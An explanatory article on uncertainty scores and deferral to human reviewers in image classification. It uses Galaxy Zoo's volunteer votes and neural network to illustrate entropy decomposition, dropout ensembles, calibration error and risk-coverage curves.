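# Uncertainty and human review in image classification, with Galaxy Zoo as the main case

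## The question, and how Galaxy Zoo works

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns an image to one of several categories, or predicts how people would label it. Astronomers use classifiers to sort galaxies by shape, and hospitals use them to screen scans. All classifiers make mistakes, and many give an estimated probability that each answer is right. People can then accept the answers with high probabilities and look at the remaining images themselves. How well this works depends on how accurate the probabilities are and how well people classify the images. Galaxy Zoo is an astronomy project in which volunteers and a neural network (a program that learns from labelled examples) classify galaxies together. Its astronomers have published the volunteers' votes and the network's predictions for hundreds of thousands of galaxies, so it is possible to check both.

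Volunteers disagreed about galaxy 100122, an image from a machine-learning competition that used Galaxy Zoo's data. 73.8% called it smooth, and most of the others saw features or a disk. A competitor noticed that galaxy 454922 looks very similar, although 93.5% of volunteers had classified it as "features or disk". JeanTate posted the pair on the project's forum, in *Are these two galaxies similarly 'smooth and rounded'*, and asked other volunteers whether the two had been classified correctly.

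A classifier could give an unreliable answer for galaxy 100122 for two reasons. The image may not contain enough information, for instance because a faint disk is lost in the background noise. This is image ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty in the technical literature), and more training does not remove it. Or the classifier may have been trained on too few galaxies of this kind to detect the detail that distinguishes 100122 from 454922. This is model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty), and more labelled examples could remove it.

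One way to tell them apart is to train several networks on the same examples and compare their predictions. Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Galaxy Zoo*, used an approximation to this comparison that takes less computation. Each network predicts the share of volunteers, written ρ, who would give a certain answer. If every network predicts ρ = 0.5, the networks agree, and the doubt lies in the image. If half of them predict 0.05 and the other half 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but the networks disagree, and labels from volunteers would help settle which are right.

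How ambiguous a galaxy looks depends on the image. In *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS*, Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues (2021) compared votes on 33,124 galaxies that volunteers had classified twice, once in older images and once in images from the Dark Energy Camera Legacy Survey (DECaLS), which show fainter light. For galaxies in which about 25% to 75% of volunteers had seen features in the older image, that share rose by a median of 13 percentage points in the newer one. The astronomers inspected samples of the galaxies with the largest rises and concluded that volunteers were correctly recognising detail that had not been visible before. The better telescope removed some doubt that more training on the older images could not have removed.

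The images used to train a network also limit what it can learn. *The Galaxy Zoo Catalogs for Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA) Survey* (2024) compares predictions by Zoobot, Galaxy Zoo's neural network, with classifications from a deeper survey of the same region of sky. The predictions lean towards "smooth", most likely because the shallower images in Zoobot's training sample did not show the disks.

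### The project and its questions

Astronomers sort galaxies by shape because shape is related to other physical properties, such as how fast a galaxy forms stars. The two main types are spirals and ellipticals, which are smoother and rounder. For most of the twentieth century, individuals or small teams made the catalogues by eye. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which covered about a quarter of the sky, made this impractical. In *Galaxy Zoo*, Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008) drew a sample of 893,212 objects from the survey. The largest earlier effort to inspect the survey by eye had reached 48,023 galaxies, and a careful catalogue by three experts held about 2,500.

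Many researchers had used colour and other measurable properties as stand-ins for shape, since most ellipticals are red and most spirals are blue. But selecting galaxies this way misses some red spirals and blue ellipticals. Among ellipticals that astronomers had picked by eye, 18% showed signs of star formation, compared with 5% in a sample that relied on stand-ins. When only one astronomer classifies each galaxy by eye, however, there is little basis for judging how confident to be in the label.

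Galaxy Zoo opened to the public in July 2007. Newcomers read a short tutorial and had to classify more than 11 of 15 test galaxies correctly before starting. Each image came with six buttons: one for ellipticals, three for spirals (clockwise, anticlockwise, and edge-on or unclear), one for mergers, and one for "star or don't know". More than 100,000 people made over 40 million classifications, about 38 per galaxy. Lintott and colleagues gave more weight to volunteers who tended to side with the majority, then called a galaxy's classification "clean" if at least 80% of the weighted votes agreed. A little over a third of the objects met this threshold.

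Galaxy Zoo 2, which ran from February 2009 to April 2010, asked volunteers for more detail about 304,122 of the larger and brighter galaxies. Willett, Lintott and colleagues (2013), in *Galaxy Zoo 2*, describe a tree of 11 questions with 37 possible answers, in which each answer determines what the volunteer sees next. The first question is whether the galaxy is smooth, has features or a disk, or is actually a star or a fault in the image. After "smooth", the volunteer says how round the galaxy is. After "features or disk", the volunteer says whether it could be a disk seen edge-on. If not, further questions cover a bar (a straight band of stars through the centre), spiral arms, how tightly the arms wind and how many there are, and the size of the central bulge. All volunteers except those who answered "star or artifact" also say whether there is anything odd.

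The galaxies in the main sample finished with a median of 44 classifications each. The result for any question is a vote fraction,

f = n_answer / n_total,

where n_answer is the number of votes for one answer and n_total the number of votes on that question. The second number varies a good deal, because volunteers reach the later questions only by way of certain earlier answers. Suppose that 40 people classify a galaxy, 20 of them see features, and 16 of those say that it is not edge-on. If 4 of the 16 then see a bar, the vote fraction for a bar is 4/16, or 0.25, although only one volunteer in ten reported one. In Galaxy Zoo 2 the bar question typically had only about ten answers.

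A vote fraction is therefore an estimate. Walmsley and colleagues treat it like an opinion poll, in which the project asks N volunteers to estimate ρ, the share of all possible volunteers who would give a particular answer. The standard error is then √(ρ(1−ρ)/N). For an evenly split galaxy, this is about 0.08 with 40 votes and 0.25 with 4. *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks* (Beck and colleagues, 2018) gives a 68% interval of 0.42 to 0.57 for a 50:50 result from 40 votes. An even split can come from an ambiguous image or, with very few votes, from chance.

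### Why volunteers cannot keep up

There are too few volunteers for the obvious remedy of asking more people. In 2019 Walmsley and colleagues estimated that collecting 40 classifications for each of some 350,000 suitable DECaLS galaxies would take about five years at the rate then. Two years later the estimate was about eight years for 314,000 galaxies, without further efforts to attract volunteers.

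Newer telescopes make the gap much wider. Mike Walmsley wrote on the Galaxy Zoo blog that "humans don't scale", since surveys keep growing while the number of volunteers stays roughly the same. He expected modern surveys to image hundreds of millions of galaxies. At the pace of the eight-year estimate, collecting 40 votes on each of a hundred million galaxies would take about 2,500 years. The project therefore has to leave most galaxies to a neural network and decide which ones people should see.

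### Handing images over

A classifier's confidence score is a number it gives for how likely its answer is to be right. The project chooses a threshold and does not accept answers that score below it. Passing those images to a person is called deferral. Coverage is the share of images that the classifier decides by itself. If it has processed N images and K of them score at or above the threshold, coverage is K/N. If E of those K answers are wrong, the error on kept cases is E/K.

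Raising the threshold never increases coverage, and it lowers the error rate on kept cases only if wrong answers tend to have low scores. If scores were unrelated to mistakes, a higher threshold would send more cases to people and leave the machine's error rate about the same.

In *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS*, Walmsley and colleagues tested their network on 11,346 galaxies with at least 34 votes each. On the smooth-or-featured question, it matched the volunteers' majority for 93.5% of them, leaving about 735 mismatches. For 3,495 of these galaxies, more than 80% of the volunteers had chosen the same answer, and there the network matched the majority 99.97% of the time, with roughly one mismatch. If the project could keep the network's answers for exactly those 3,495 and defer the rest to people, coverage would be 31% and the error on kept cases 0.03%. Nearly every mistake would be among the deferred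 images. But that split relies on volunteers' votes, which nobody has for a new galaxy, so a confidence score has to sort the galaxies from the images alone.

### Three tests

Whether a project should hand images over to people depends on three conditions, which researchers can test separately. The machine must give low confidence scores to the images it gets wrong. People must classify those images better than the machine does. The combination must also do better than either people or the machine alone, with the resources the project has.

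*Galaxy Zoo* (2025), the catalogue for the Cosmic Dawn survey, cites an earlier finding that Zoobot's errors occur mainly where the volunteers' vote fraction lies between 0.4 and 0.6. This is an encouraging sign that the network makes most of its mistakes on doubtful cases, but it only ties the errors to disagreement among people. It remains to be shown that the network's own score is low for the same galaxies.

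People may not classify an unclear image better than a model does, because a blurred image is blurred for them too. In a sister project that matches radio signals to the galaxies they come from, *Radio Galaxy Zoo* (2015) compares volunteers with experts on 100 images. The volunteers' most common answer matched the experts' for 74 of them. Many of the disagreements were over images with a complicated structure, and for at least one source the experts could not agree among themselves. When the image itself is ambiguous, deferring to people may give a more honest record of the disagreement without giving a better answer.

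Walmsley and colleagues cite work by Wright and colleagues (2017) on supernovae, which are exploding stars, where combining volunteers' classifications with a network's predictions gave better results than either did alone. But that method needs human votes on every image, which Galaxy Zoo cannot collect. Combining the two is harder when people see only a small share of the images, and a test then has to count the human answers used as well as the errors that remain.

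### What counts as a right answer

In most of these comparisons, the "right answer" is the volunteers' vote. An accuracy of 99% means the network agreed with the volunteers 99% of the time, so their shared mistakes count as correct. Lintott and colleagues warned early on that people can agree on a wrong classification. Volunteers' answers also depend on the wording of the question. In *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS*, when the choices were only "yes" and "no", a majority of volunteers reported a bar in 120 of 220 galaxies where an expert had found one. After the choices changed to "strong", "weak" and "no", a majority reported a bar in 184. A network trained on the earlier answers would have been marked correct when it missed the same bars as the volunteers.

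The vote also describes the image and not the galaxy. Distant galaxies look smaller and fainter, so volunteers see fewer features in them. Galaxy Zoo publishes corrected vote fractions that estimate how each galaxy would look if it were closer, but Walmsley and colleagues trained and tested their network on the raw votes. They reasoned that a prediction of what volunteers would say about an image should depend only on what they can see in it.

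Willett and colleagues point out that a 50:50 split between "smooth" and "features or disk" may accurately describe a galaxy that has both a strong central bulge and a strong disk. For such a galaxy, an even split is also the best prediction a network can make. If astronomers accept only answers with more than 80% of the vote, over half of the galaxies have no class on the opening question. They can instead use the vote fractions as weights, so that a galaxy with 0.6 for "smooth" and 0.3 for "features or disk" adds 0.6 to the count of smooth galaxies and 0.3 to the count of galaxies with features or a disk.

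Ordinary accuracy figures don't show how closely volunteers were divided, because they reduce each galaxy's votes to the most popular answer. If 21 of 40 volunteers choose "featured", that becomes the correct answer, and a predicted vote fraction of 48% counts as an error even though it is less than two votes from the result. The network in *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* counted spiral arms with 98.6% accuracy where volunteers were confident and 77.4% overall. Some of that difference must come from galaxies with no meaningful correct answer. Comparing predicted and actual vote fractions avoids this problem, and the predictions were typically well within 0.1 of the actual fractions.

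Walmsley and colleagues also compared the network with people, using 387 galaxies that the project had accidentally uploaded more than once. Each galaxy therefore had over 75 votes, enough for its vote fraction to stand in for the true share ρ. For a typical question, it took around 10 volunteers to come as close to that share as the network did. If an image goes to only five volunteers, their vote fraction may therefore be less accurate than the network's prediction. However, 10 is an average, and the images that a project defers are unlikely to be average ones.

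## Getting an uncertainty score from an image classifier

A neural network processes an image in layers, each made of simple units that combine numbers from the layer before. The last layer of a classifier usually has one unit for each possible answer, and each unit produces a score. These scores can be negative or greater than 1, so they are not yet probabilities. A function called softmax converts them. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

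p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_i is the score for answer i and the sum runs over all the answers.

Suppose a network gives a galaxy scores of 2 for "smooth", 1 for "features or disk" and 0 for "star or artifact". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest, 0.67, is the simplest confidence score, and the network already computes it.

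The uncertainty score from an ordinary softmax network is hard to improve on. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 ways of estimating uncertainty, mainly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One test measured how often a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty than a right one, and most of the methods scored within 1.4 percentage points of an ordinary softmax network.

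Softmax probabilities are an incomplete measure of uncertainty. They depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores in the example would not change them. They always add up to 1 across the available answers, even if none of those answers fits the image. Doubling the three scores would keep "smooth" as the most probable answer but raise its probability to 0.87, so two networks can choose the same answers with quite different confidence. A single network's probabilities also don't show what another network, trained on the same galaxies, would have predicted.

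### Ensembles and repeated passes

Training starts from random numbers, so training twice on the same galaxies produces two different networks. Their predictions should be similar for galaxies that resemble many of the training examples. For other galaxies, the examples may fit several answers, and the networks can give different ones. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately in this way, and its prediction is the average of theirs. With five networks, both training and prediction take five times as much computation.

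Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that takes less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step, which discourages the network from depending too much on a few of them. Normally all the units are on when the network makes predictions. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random during prediction and passes the same image through the network many times. Each pass uses a slightly different network, so the predictions vary. The method needs only one training run, but prediction time is multiplied by the number of passes.

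*Galaxy Zoo* (2019) describes the first version of Galaxy Zoo's network, which switched off half of the units in its dropout layers and made 30 passes. Before each pass, the program also flipped, rotated and cropped the image at random, since a galaxy's shape does not depend on its orientation. Some of the variation between passes therefore comes from these changes.

Switching off units in one network differs from training many networks. Switching off a larger share of units also generally makes the predictions look more uncertain, and the astronomers chose one half by convention. They suggested either adjusting this share until the predicted uncertainty matched the actual errors, or training several networks.

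In *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS*, Walmsley and colleagues combined the two methods by training five networks for the published catalogue and using dropout in each. Training took about 24 hours per network on one graphics processor. A single pass took about 6 milliseconds, and all the passes for one galaxy took about 160 milliseconds. At that speed, one processor could finish the catalogue's 313,789 galaxies in about 14 hours. A hundred million galaxies would take it about six months, compared with a week at one pass per galaxy.

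The extra training seems worthwhile when a project has the resources for it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of methods on medical images in which the network had to outline structures such as lung nodules and tumours. Ensembles generally gave the best results, and dropout did slightly better than the other methods that need little computation. A plausible reason is that separate training runs produce different networks, while dropout only produces variations of one network.

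### Predicting how volunteers would vote

In most image classification, each training image has one correct label, and a probability of 0.67 for "smooth" estimates the chance that "smooth" is correct. Galaxy Zoo's training images have volunteers' votes instead, and its network learns from them to predict ρ, the share of volunteers who would choose an answer. The 2019 network still ended in a softmax, with two units, to keep the prediction between 0 and 1. But a prediction of 0.5 means that about half of volunteers would choose the answer, and that prediction can be accurate.

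To train the network, the astronomers needed a formula that connects ρ to the votes. They treated each volunteer as having the same chance ρ of giving the answer, independently of the others. The number of volunteers k out of N who give it then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin:

P(k | ρ, N) = [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] ρ^k (1 − ρ)^(N−k)

Nobody can observe ρ, so the network's output f takes its place. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. It is easier to work with the logarithm of the probability, and the factorials do not depend on the network, so they drop out. What remains for each galaxy is

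k log f + (N − k) log(1 − f).

Training maximises the sum of this expression over all the galaxies. (The 2019 paper calls it a quantity to minimise, which would be backwards. The code in Walmsley's 2020 article for programmers, also titled *Galaxy Zoo*, puts a minus sign in front.) For a single galaxy, the expression is highest when f equals the vote fraction k/N, and the number of votes determines how quickly it falls as f moves away from that value.

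If 1 of 4 volunteers reports a bar in one galaxy and 10 of 40 report a bar in another, the vote fraction is 0.25 for both. If the network predicts ρ = 0.5 for both, training should correct it more strongly for the second galaxy, which has more votes. The result from four votes is only 1.7 times as probable under ρ = 0.25 as under ρ = 0.5, so the correction is small. The result from 40 votes is about 187 times as probable under ρ = 0.25, and the correction is ten times as large. A common alternative, minimising the squared difference between the prediction and the vote fraction, would treat the two galaxies as equally strong evidence.

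This weighting lets the network learn from galaxies with few votes while limiting the effect of chance in those votes. Earlier projects had often trained only on galaxies with a clear majority, discarding many of the volunteers' answers. For the bar question, however, the 2019 network failed to learn at all when the astronomers included galaxies with fewer than ten bar votes. They thought this might be because nearly all of these galaxies were smooth and had no bar, which left the training set very unbalanced.

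The binomial formula also gives a range of likely vote counts for each prediction. If f is 0.5 and 40 people vote, the expected count is 20, with a standard deviation of about 3. A single pass gives one binomial distribution, while averaging 30 passes gives a mixture of 30 binomials with different centres, which is usually wider. The single-pass distributions were too narrow, and averaging reduced the problem.

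### Several possible answers

Volunteers do not all have the same chance of giving an answer, because some consistently see things differently from others. Real vote counts therefore vary more than the binomial formula allows, and the mismatch is worst when ρ is close to 0 or 1. If the network predicts 0.01, the chance of three or more votes out of 40 is less than 1% under the formula, yet three people misunderstanding the question would be enough to produce that result. Training heavily penalizes a network that makes such predictions. The astronomers suggested that this was why their network tended to avoid extreme values.

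*Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* changed the network to predict a distribution over possible values of ρ instead of a single value. For a question with two answers, this is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α+β). When both parameters are 2, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.22. When both are 50, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.05. One network can therefore distinguish a galaxy whose vote share it predicts precisely from one whose share could be almost anything.

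The Dirichlet distribution extends this to any number of answers, with one parameter for each. For the revised bar question ("strong", "weak" or "no"), parameters of 2, 6 and 12 would mean expected vote fractions of 10%, 30% and 60%. Parameters of 10, 30 and 60 would give the same fractions with less uncertainty. To score a prediction against the actual votes, training averages over every possible set of vote shares:

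P(k | α, N) = ∫ Multinomial(k | ρ, N) Dirichlet(ρ | α) dρ

Here k, ρ and α are lists with one entry per answer, and the multinomial extends the binomial to more than two answers. The integral has an exact formula, so the program need not approximate it. Walmsley and colleagues kept the parameters between 1 and 100. Values below 1 can produce a distribution concentrated at both extremes, and values much above 100 can make the network implausibly certain.

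The new network also predicts answers to all the questions in the tree at once, while the earlier version needed a separate network for each. Features that help it recognise spiral arms can then help it count them. If no volunteer reached the bar question for a galaxy, N is zero for that question and the probability of the recorded votes is 1 whatever the network predicts. The galaxy then has no effect on what the network learns about bars, so a minimum number of bar votes was no longer needed. The final training set contained all 249,581 galaxies in the campaign with at least three classifications.

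### Splitting total uncertainty in two

Deciding what to do with a doubtful image is easier if the score shows where the doubt comes from. The usual method begins with entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. Entropy is 0 when one answer is certain. For two equally likely answers it is 1 bit.

Suppose there are T passes, from dropout or from an ensemble. Pass t gives answer y a probability p_t(y), and p̄(y) is the average over all the passes. The total uncertainty is the entropy of that average. Because p̄ is the mean of the p_t,

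H(p̄) = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_y p_t(y) log₂ p̄(y).

The logarithm of p̄(y) equals log₂ p_t(y) minus log₂[p_t(y)/p̄(y)]. Substituting this gives two terms:

H(p̄) = (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t) + (1/T) Σ_t Σ_y p_t(y) log₂[p_t(y)/p̄(y)].

The term (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t) is the expected entropy, the average uncertainty of the individual passes. It estimates the ambiguity of the image. The remaining term is the mutual information, which measures how far the individual passes lie from their average. It is zero if they all agree and positive otherwise, and it estimates the model's uncertainty. It is also the amount we would expect to learn from one volunteer's answer about which version of the network is right.

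Consider one vote on whether each of two galaxies has features. Both have an average prediction of 0.5.

| | Galaxy A | Galaxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.5 in every pass | 0.05 in half the passes, 0.95 in the other half |
| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.71 bits |

For galaxy B, each pass has an entropy of −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, which is 0.22 + 0.07, or about 0.29. Subtracting this from the total of 1 leaves 0.71.

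For Galaxy A, a person needs to decide whether an even split is good enough for the research at hand or whether the galaxy needs a closer look. The network needs more training data to handle Galaxy B, and votes on that galaxy could also improve the network's predictions for similar ones.

Galaxy Zoo applies the formulas to the number of votes k instead of a single vote. With ten votes, galaxy A's total uncertainty is about 2.7 bits because there are more possible results, and its mutual information is still zero. Galaxy B's mutual information rises to almost 1 bit, since ten votes would nearly always show which half of the passes is right. Scores are therefore only comparable between galaxies if they are calculated for the same number of votes.

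The formulas measure model uncertainty by comparing passes, so a wide Dirichlet distribution within a single pass does not count towards it. Evidential networks use that width as a measure of model uncertainty and need only one pass.

Total uncertainty can be high for reasons that neither volunteers nor training will fix. When Walmsley and colleagues ranked galaxies by the entropy of their predicted votes, the most uncertain were barely visible. The source catalogue listed the wrong sizes for them, so the program had cropped the images badly, and they need to be cropped again. More generally, *JUCAL* (2026) points out that image ambiguity is irreducible only for a fixed set of measurements, and that additional measurements can reduce it, as the deeper DECaLS images did.

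### Whether the split works in practice

The two galaxies are an idealised case. With real images, the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the same formulas to 12 methods on ImageNet, including dropout and ensembles, and ranked the images by expected entropy and by mutual information. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.78 and 0.99, so a project would have picked out much the same images with either estimate.

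Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous photographs are also relatively rare in ImageNet's training data. The researchers estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45. They got a much lower correlation, 0.15, by pairing two unrelated scores: ordinary softmax and a measure of how far an image lies from the training images. The distance measure had an advantage because the researchers tuned it on the same type of image damage they used to test it. When they made the damage more severe, it was no longer ahead.

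One reason for the overlap is that a network has to learn from training examples how ambiguous an image is. If those include few galaxies of some type, its estimate of how volunteers would split their votes on them is unreliable. Each pass might predict a value near 0.5 when volunteers would agree, and the formula would then count the uncertainty as image ambiguity, although it comes from a lack of training data.

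Christensen and colleagues got somewhat better results with their medical images. They tested whether the image ambiguity estimate predicted doctors' disagreements better than the model uncertainty estimate did, and whether the model uncertainty estimate was better at detecting unfamiliar images. For most combinations of methods and tasks, the estimate that theory recommends did perform better, and ensembles separated the two best. But for every method designed to measure model uncertainty, that uncertainty averaged less than a fifth of image ambiguity, so the total was nearly the same as image ambiguity alone. Multiplying model uncertainty by a constant before adding the two did not help. The tests used small, cropped images from three collections, and the researchers caution that their measure of separation does not directly show whether the two estimates are independent.

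Estimates of image ambiguity and model uncertainty can measure much of the same thing. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) compared both estimates with disagreement among people who labelled facial expressions. The rank correlation was 0.657 for image ambiguity and 0.586 for model uncertainty. The difference is larger than chance would explain, but model uncertainty is supposed to measure gaps in training, so it should not follow human disagreement almost as closely as the ambiguity estimate does.

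### Training a separate output for each kind

Some researchers think the formulas are the problem. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Tomov and colleagues that quite different combinations of image ambiguity and model uncertainty can lead to the same best prediction. No calculation from that prediction alone can distinguish them. Galaxies A and B are an example, since both have an average of 0.5. The proof does not by itself rule out a split based on disagreement among an ensemble's members, because that disagreement provides information beyond the average. The high correlations on ImageNet are stronger evidence against such a split.

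Mukherjee and colleagues instead gave their network two separate outputs. They trained one to predict how much the human labellers disagreed and the other to predict the size of the network's own errors, and arranged the training so that neither could influence the other. The correlation between the outputs fell to around zero. They acknowledge that this does not prove each output measures what it should. The second output is a particular problem because networks also make errors on ambiguous cases, so an output trained on errors could learn to recognise those cases.

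The method works best with several human labels for each example. In tests on text, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.785 between estimated and actual ambiguity when the network had trained on labellers' disagreement, and 0.523 when it had not. Galaxy Zoo already has several labels per image, and its network trains on the full distribution of votes, so it learns to predict 0.5 for a galaxy whose votes split evenly. An ordinary classifier trains on only one label per image. Galaxy Zoo's estimates of image ambiguity should therefore be better than those in the ImageNet tests, although none of these studies used galaxies.

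### Objections to the distinction itself

Most of these tests use disagreement among people as the true measure of image ambiguity. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), for instance, divides the entropy of people's votes by its maximum possible value, so that 0 means everyone agreed and 1 means an even split. If the votes on galaxy 100122 are counted as either "smooth" or "not smooth", the 73.8% for "smooth" gives a value of 0.83.

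But people can also disagree because some of them lack knowledge. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) notes that vote entropy measures image ambiguity and lack of knowledge together. It assumes that lack of knowledge matters little in its data, which are mostly images of everyday objects such as cars and aeroplanes. The assumption is weaker for galaxies, because volunteers reported more bars after the answer options changed. A network that predicted the earlier votes perfectly would have counted the effect of the wording as image ambiguity.

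Model uncertainty also has no agreed definition. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a case like galaxy B, in which a network has narrowed the possibilities to two opposite predictions. Model uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if it means the number of them, because there are only two. A third definition is based on how much training data lies near the image.

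These definitions can rank galaxies in opposite orders. If the passes for a galaxy C were spread evenly from 0 to 1, their average would again be 0.5, but the mutual information for one vote would be 0.28 bits, well below galaxy B's 0.71. Mutual information ranks B first because a single vote on B would be more informative. Someone looking for the galaxies about which the network has learned least would rank C first, because its passes rule out no value, while B's rule out nearly all of them.

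Kirchhof and colleagues raise similar doubts about image ambiguity. If a simple network cannot detect faint spiral arms however many examples it is trained on, some researchers would call the remaining uncertainty irreducible, while others would say that a more powerful network could remove it. They mainly criticize the use of these terms for chatbots, which can ask a user for more information, and accept that the two numbers have been useful in more structured tasks such as classification. For a project like Galaxy Zoo, mutual information can be a good way to choose galaxies for training even if it is a poor measure of everything the network has not learned.

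## Testing whether the score predicts errors

Softmax probability, entropy or mutual information could serve as the score that decides which images people review. To choose among them, a project needs labelled images that the network did not train on. It can then check whether the network's wrong answers tend to have lower softmax probabilities, or higher entropy or mutual information, than its correct ones.

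### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, 90% of answers with a score of 0.9 should be correct. A classifier ranks well if its right answers get higher scores than its wrong ones, even if the scores are poorly calibrated.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Program A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, but because every score is the same, an investor can't use the scores to tell which 5% of the predictions are wrong. Program B is right only 40% of the time, and it gives 0.6 to every correct prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one.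 It is poorly calibrated, since predictions at 0.6 should be right 60% of the time but are always right. However, an investor who acted only on those predictions would never act on a wrong one.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

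ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) |acc_m − conf_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total, acc_m is the share of right answers in the bin and conf_m is its average confidence. Program A has an ECE of 0. For program B, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.4 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.4.

A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong answer, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for program A, which is no better than chance, and 1 for program B.

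### The curve of error against coverage

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and we sort them by score. The 800 with the highest scores include 16 errors, and the other 200 include 64. If we accept every label, the error rate is 80/1,000, or 8%. If we accept only the labels of the 800 highest-scoring images, coverage is 80% and the error rate on those images is 16/800, or 2%. People review the remaining 200, on which the classifier's error rate is 64/200, or 32%.

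Repeating this calculation for every possible cut gives the risk-coverage curve, which plots error against coverage. If the scores were unrelated to mistakes, the curve would be roughly flat at 8%. If the ranking were perfect, all 80 errors would have the lowest scores, and the classifier could keep the other 920 images without a mistake. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a real classifier falls short of this ideal. In the example, the shortfall at 80% coverage is 2 percentage points.

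Even the best possible score would leave some of that shortfall, because whether the classifier's answer matches the label on an ambiguous image is partly chance. Rabanser and Papernot drew separate curves for the photographs on which human labellers disagreed most, and found that accuracy on kept cases fell as disagreement rose.

The test set also has to be large enough. If 16 of 800 images are misclassified, the measured error rate is 2%, with a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 800), or about half a percentage point, so the true error rate could plausibly be from 1% to 3%.

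Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. This can be misleading if two curves cross. Galil and colleagues compared two classifiers on ImageNet. EfficientNet-V2-XL had the higher overall accuracy and the smaller area, but did not exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. A project that can accept at most 5% errors should therefore find the coverage at which each classifier meets that limit.

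### What rescaling can and cannot repair

Suppose that the average confidence in the example is 0.99 for the surest 800 images and 0.90 for the other 200. The classifier is actually right on 98% and 68% of them. If we treat the two groups as bins, the calibration error is

0.8 × |0.98 − 0.99| + 0.2 × |0.68 − 0.90| = 0.008 + 0.044 = 0.052.

If we lower all the scores so that the averages become 0.98 and 0.68, while keeping the images in the same order, the calibration error falls to zero. But the 800 highest-scoring images are still the same, with the same 16 errors, and people still get the other 200. Only the ranking matters when a project defers a fixed share of its images, for instance because volunteers have time for just 200.

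Calibration matters when a project treats the scores as probabilities of being correct. For example, it might keep every answer that scores above 0.95, expecting fewer than 5% of them to be wrong. An overconfident classifier would let through too many mistakes, while an underconfident one would send people images that it would have got right. A project with enough labelled images can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold from the curve of error against coverage.

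Some calibration methods make ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the same number, so the scores no longer rank the images in that bin. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using histogram binning for deferral.

### Galaxy Zoo's test

The 2019 paper, *Galaxy Zoo*, tests whether the network's probabilities for the possible vote counts are calibrated. The astronomers set aside 2,500 galaxies for the "smooth" question and 2,500 for the bar question. For each galaxy, they took the most likely vote fraction and added up the predicted probabilities of all the fractions within a certain distance of it. The sum over all the galaxies is the number that should fall within that distance if the network is well calibrated. They compared it with the number that did:

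coverage error = (expected − actual) / actual.

("Coverage" here refers to how many galaxies fall within the predicted range, and has nothing to do with the share of images that the machine decides.)

For bars, the network's probabilities implied that 2,320 of the 2,500 galaxies, or 93%, would have a vote fraction within 0.20 of the prediction. In fact 2,075 did, or 83%. The difference of 245, divided by 2,075, gives a coverage error of 11.8%. The table shows the results at other distances, for a single pass and the average of 30 dropout passes.

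| Distance from predicted vote fraction | Smooth, single pass | Smooth, with dropout | Bar, single pass | Bar, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49.6% | 16.5% | 92.2% | 45.5% |
| 0.05 | 38.5% | 13.4% | 85.5% | 42.4% |
| 0.10 | 26.1% | 9.4% | 57.8% | 29.2% |
| 0.20 | 7.9% | 5.4% | 22.6% | 11.8% |

All the errors are positive, so the network was overconfident throughout. Dropout reduced the errors in every row, especially for "smooth" at short distances. The bar predictions were worse, perhaps because the network had only about 53,500 galaxies to learn from, compared with 176,328 for "smooth".

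The top row is a very strict test. With 40 votes, a distance of 0.02 is less than one vote, so the network has to predict the exact count. Few astronomers need that much precision. The bottom row's limit of 0.20 is closer to what they need, but a difference that large can still change the majority answer, for instance if the network predicts 0.6 and the volunteers' vote fraction is 0.4.

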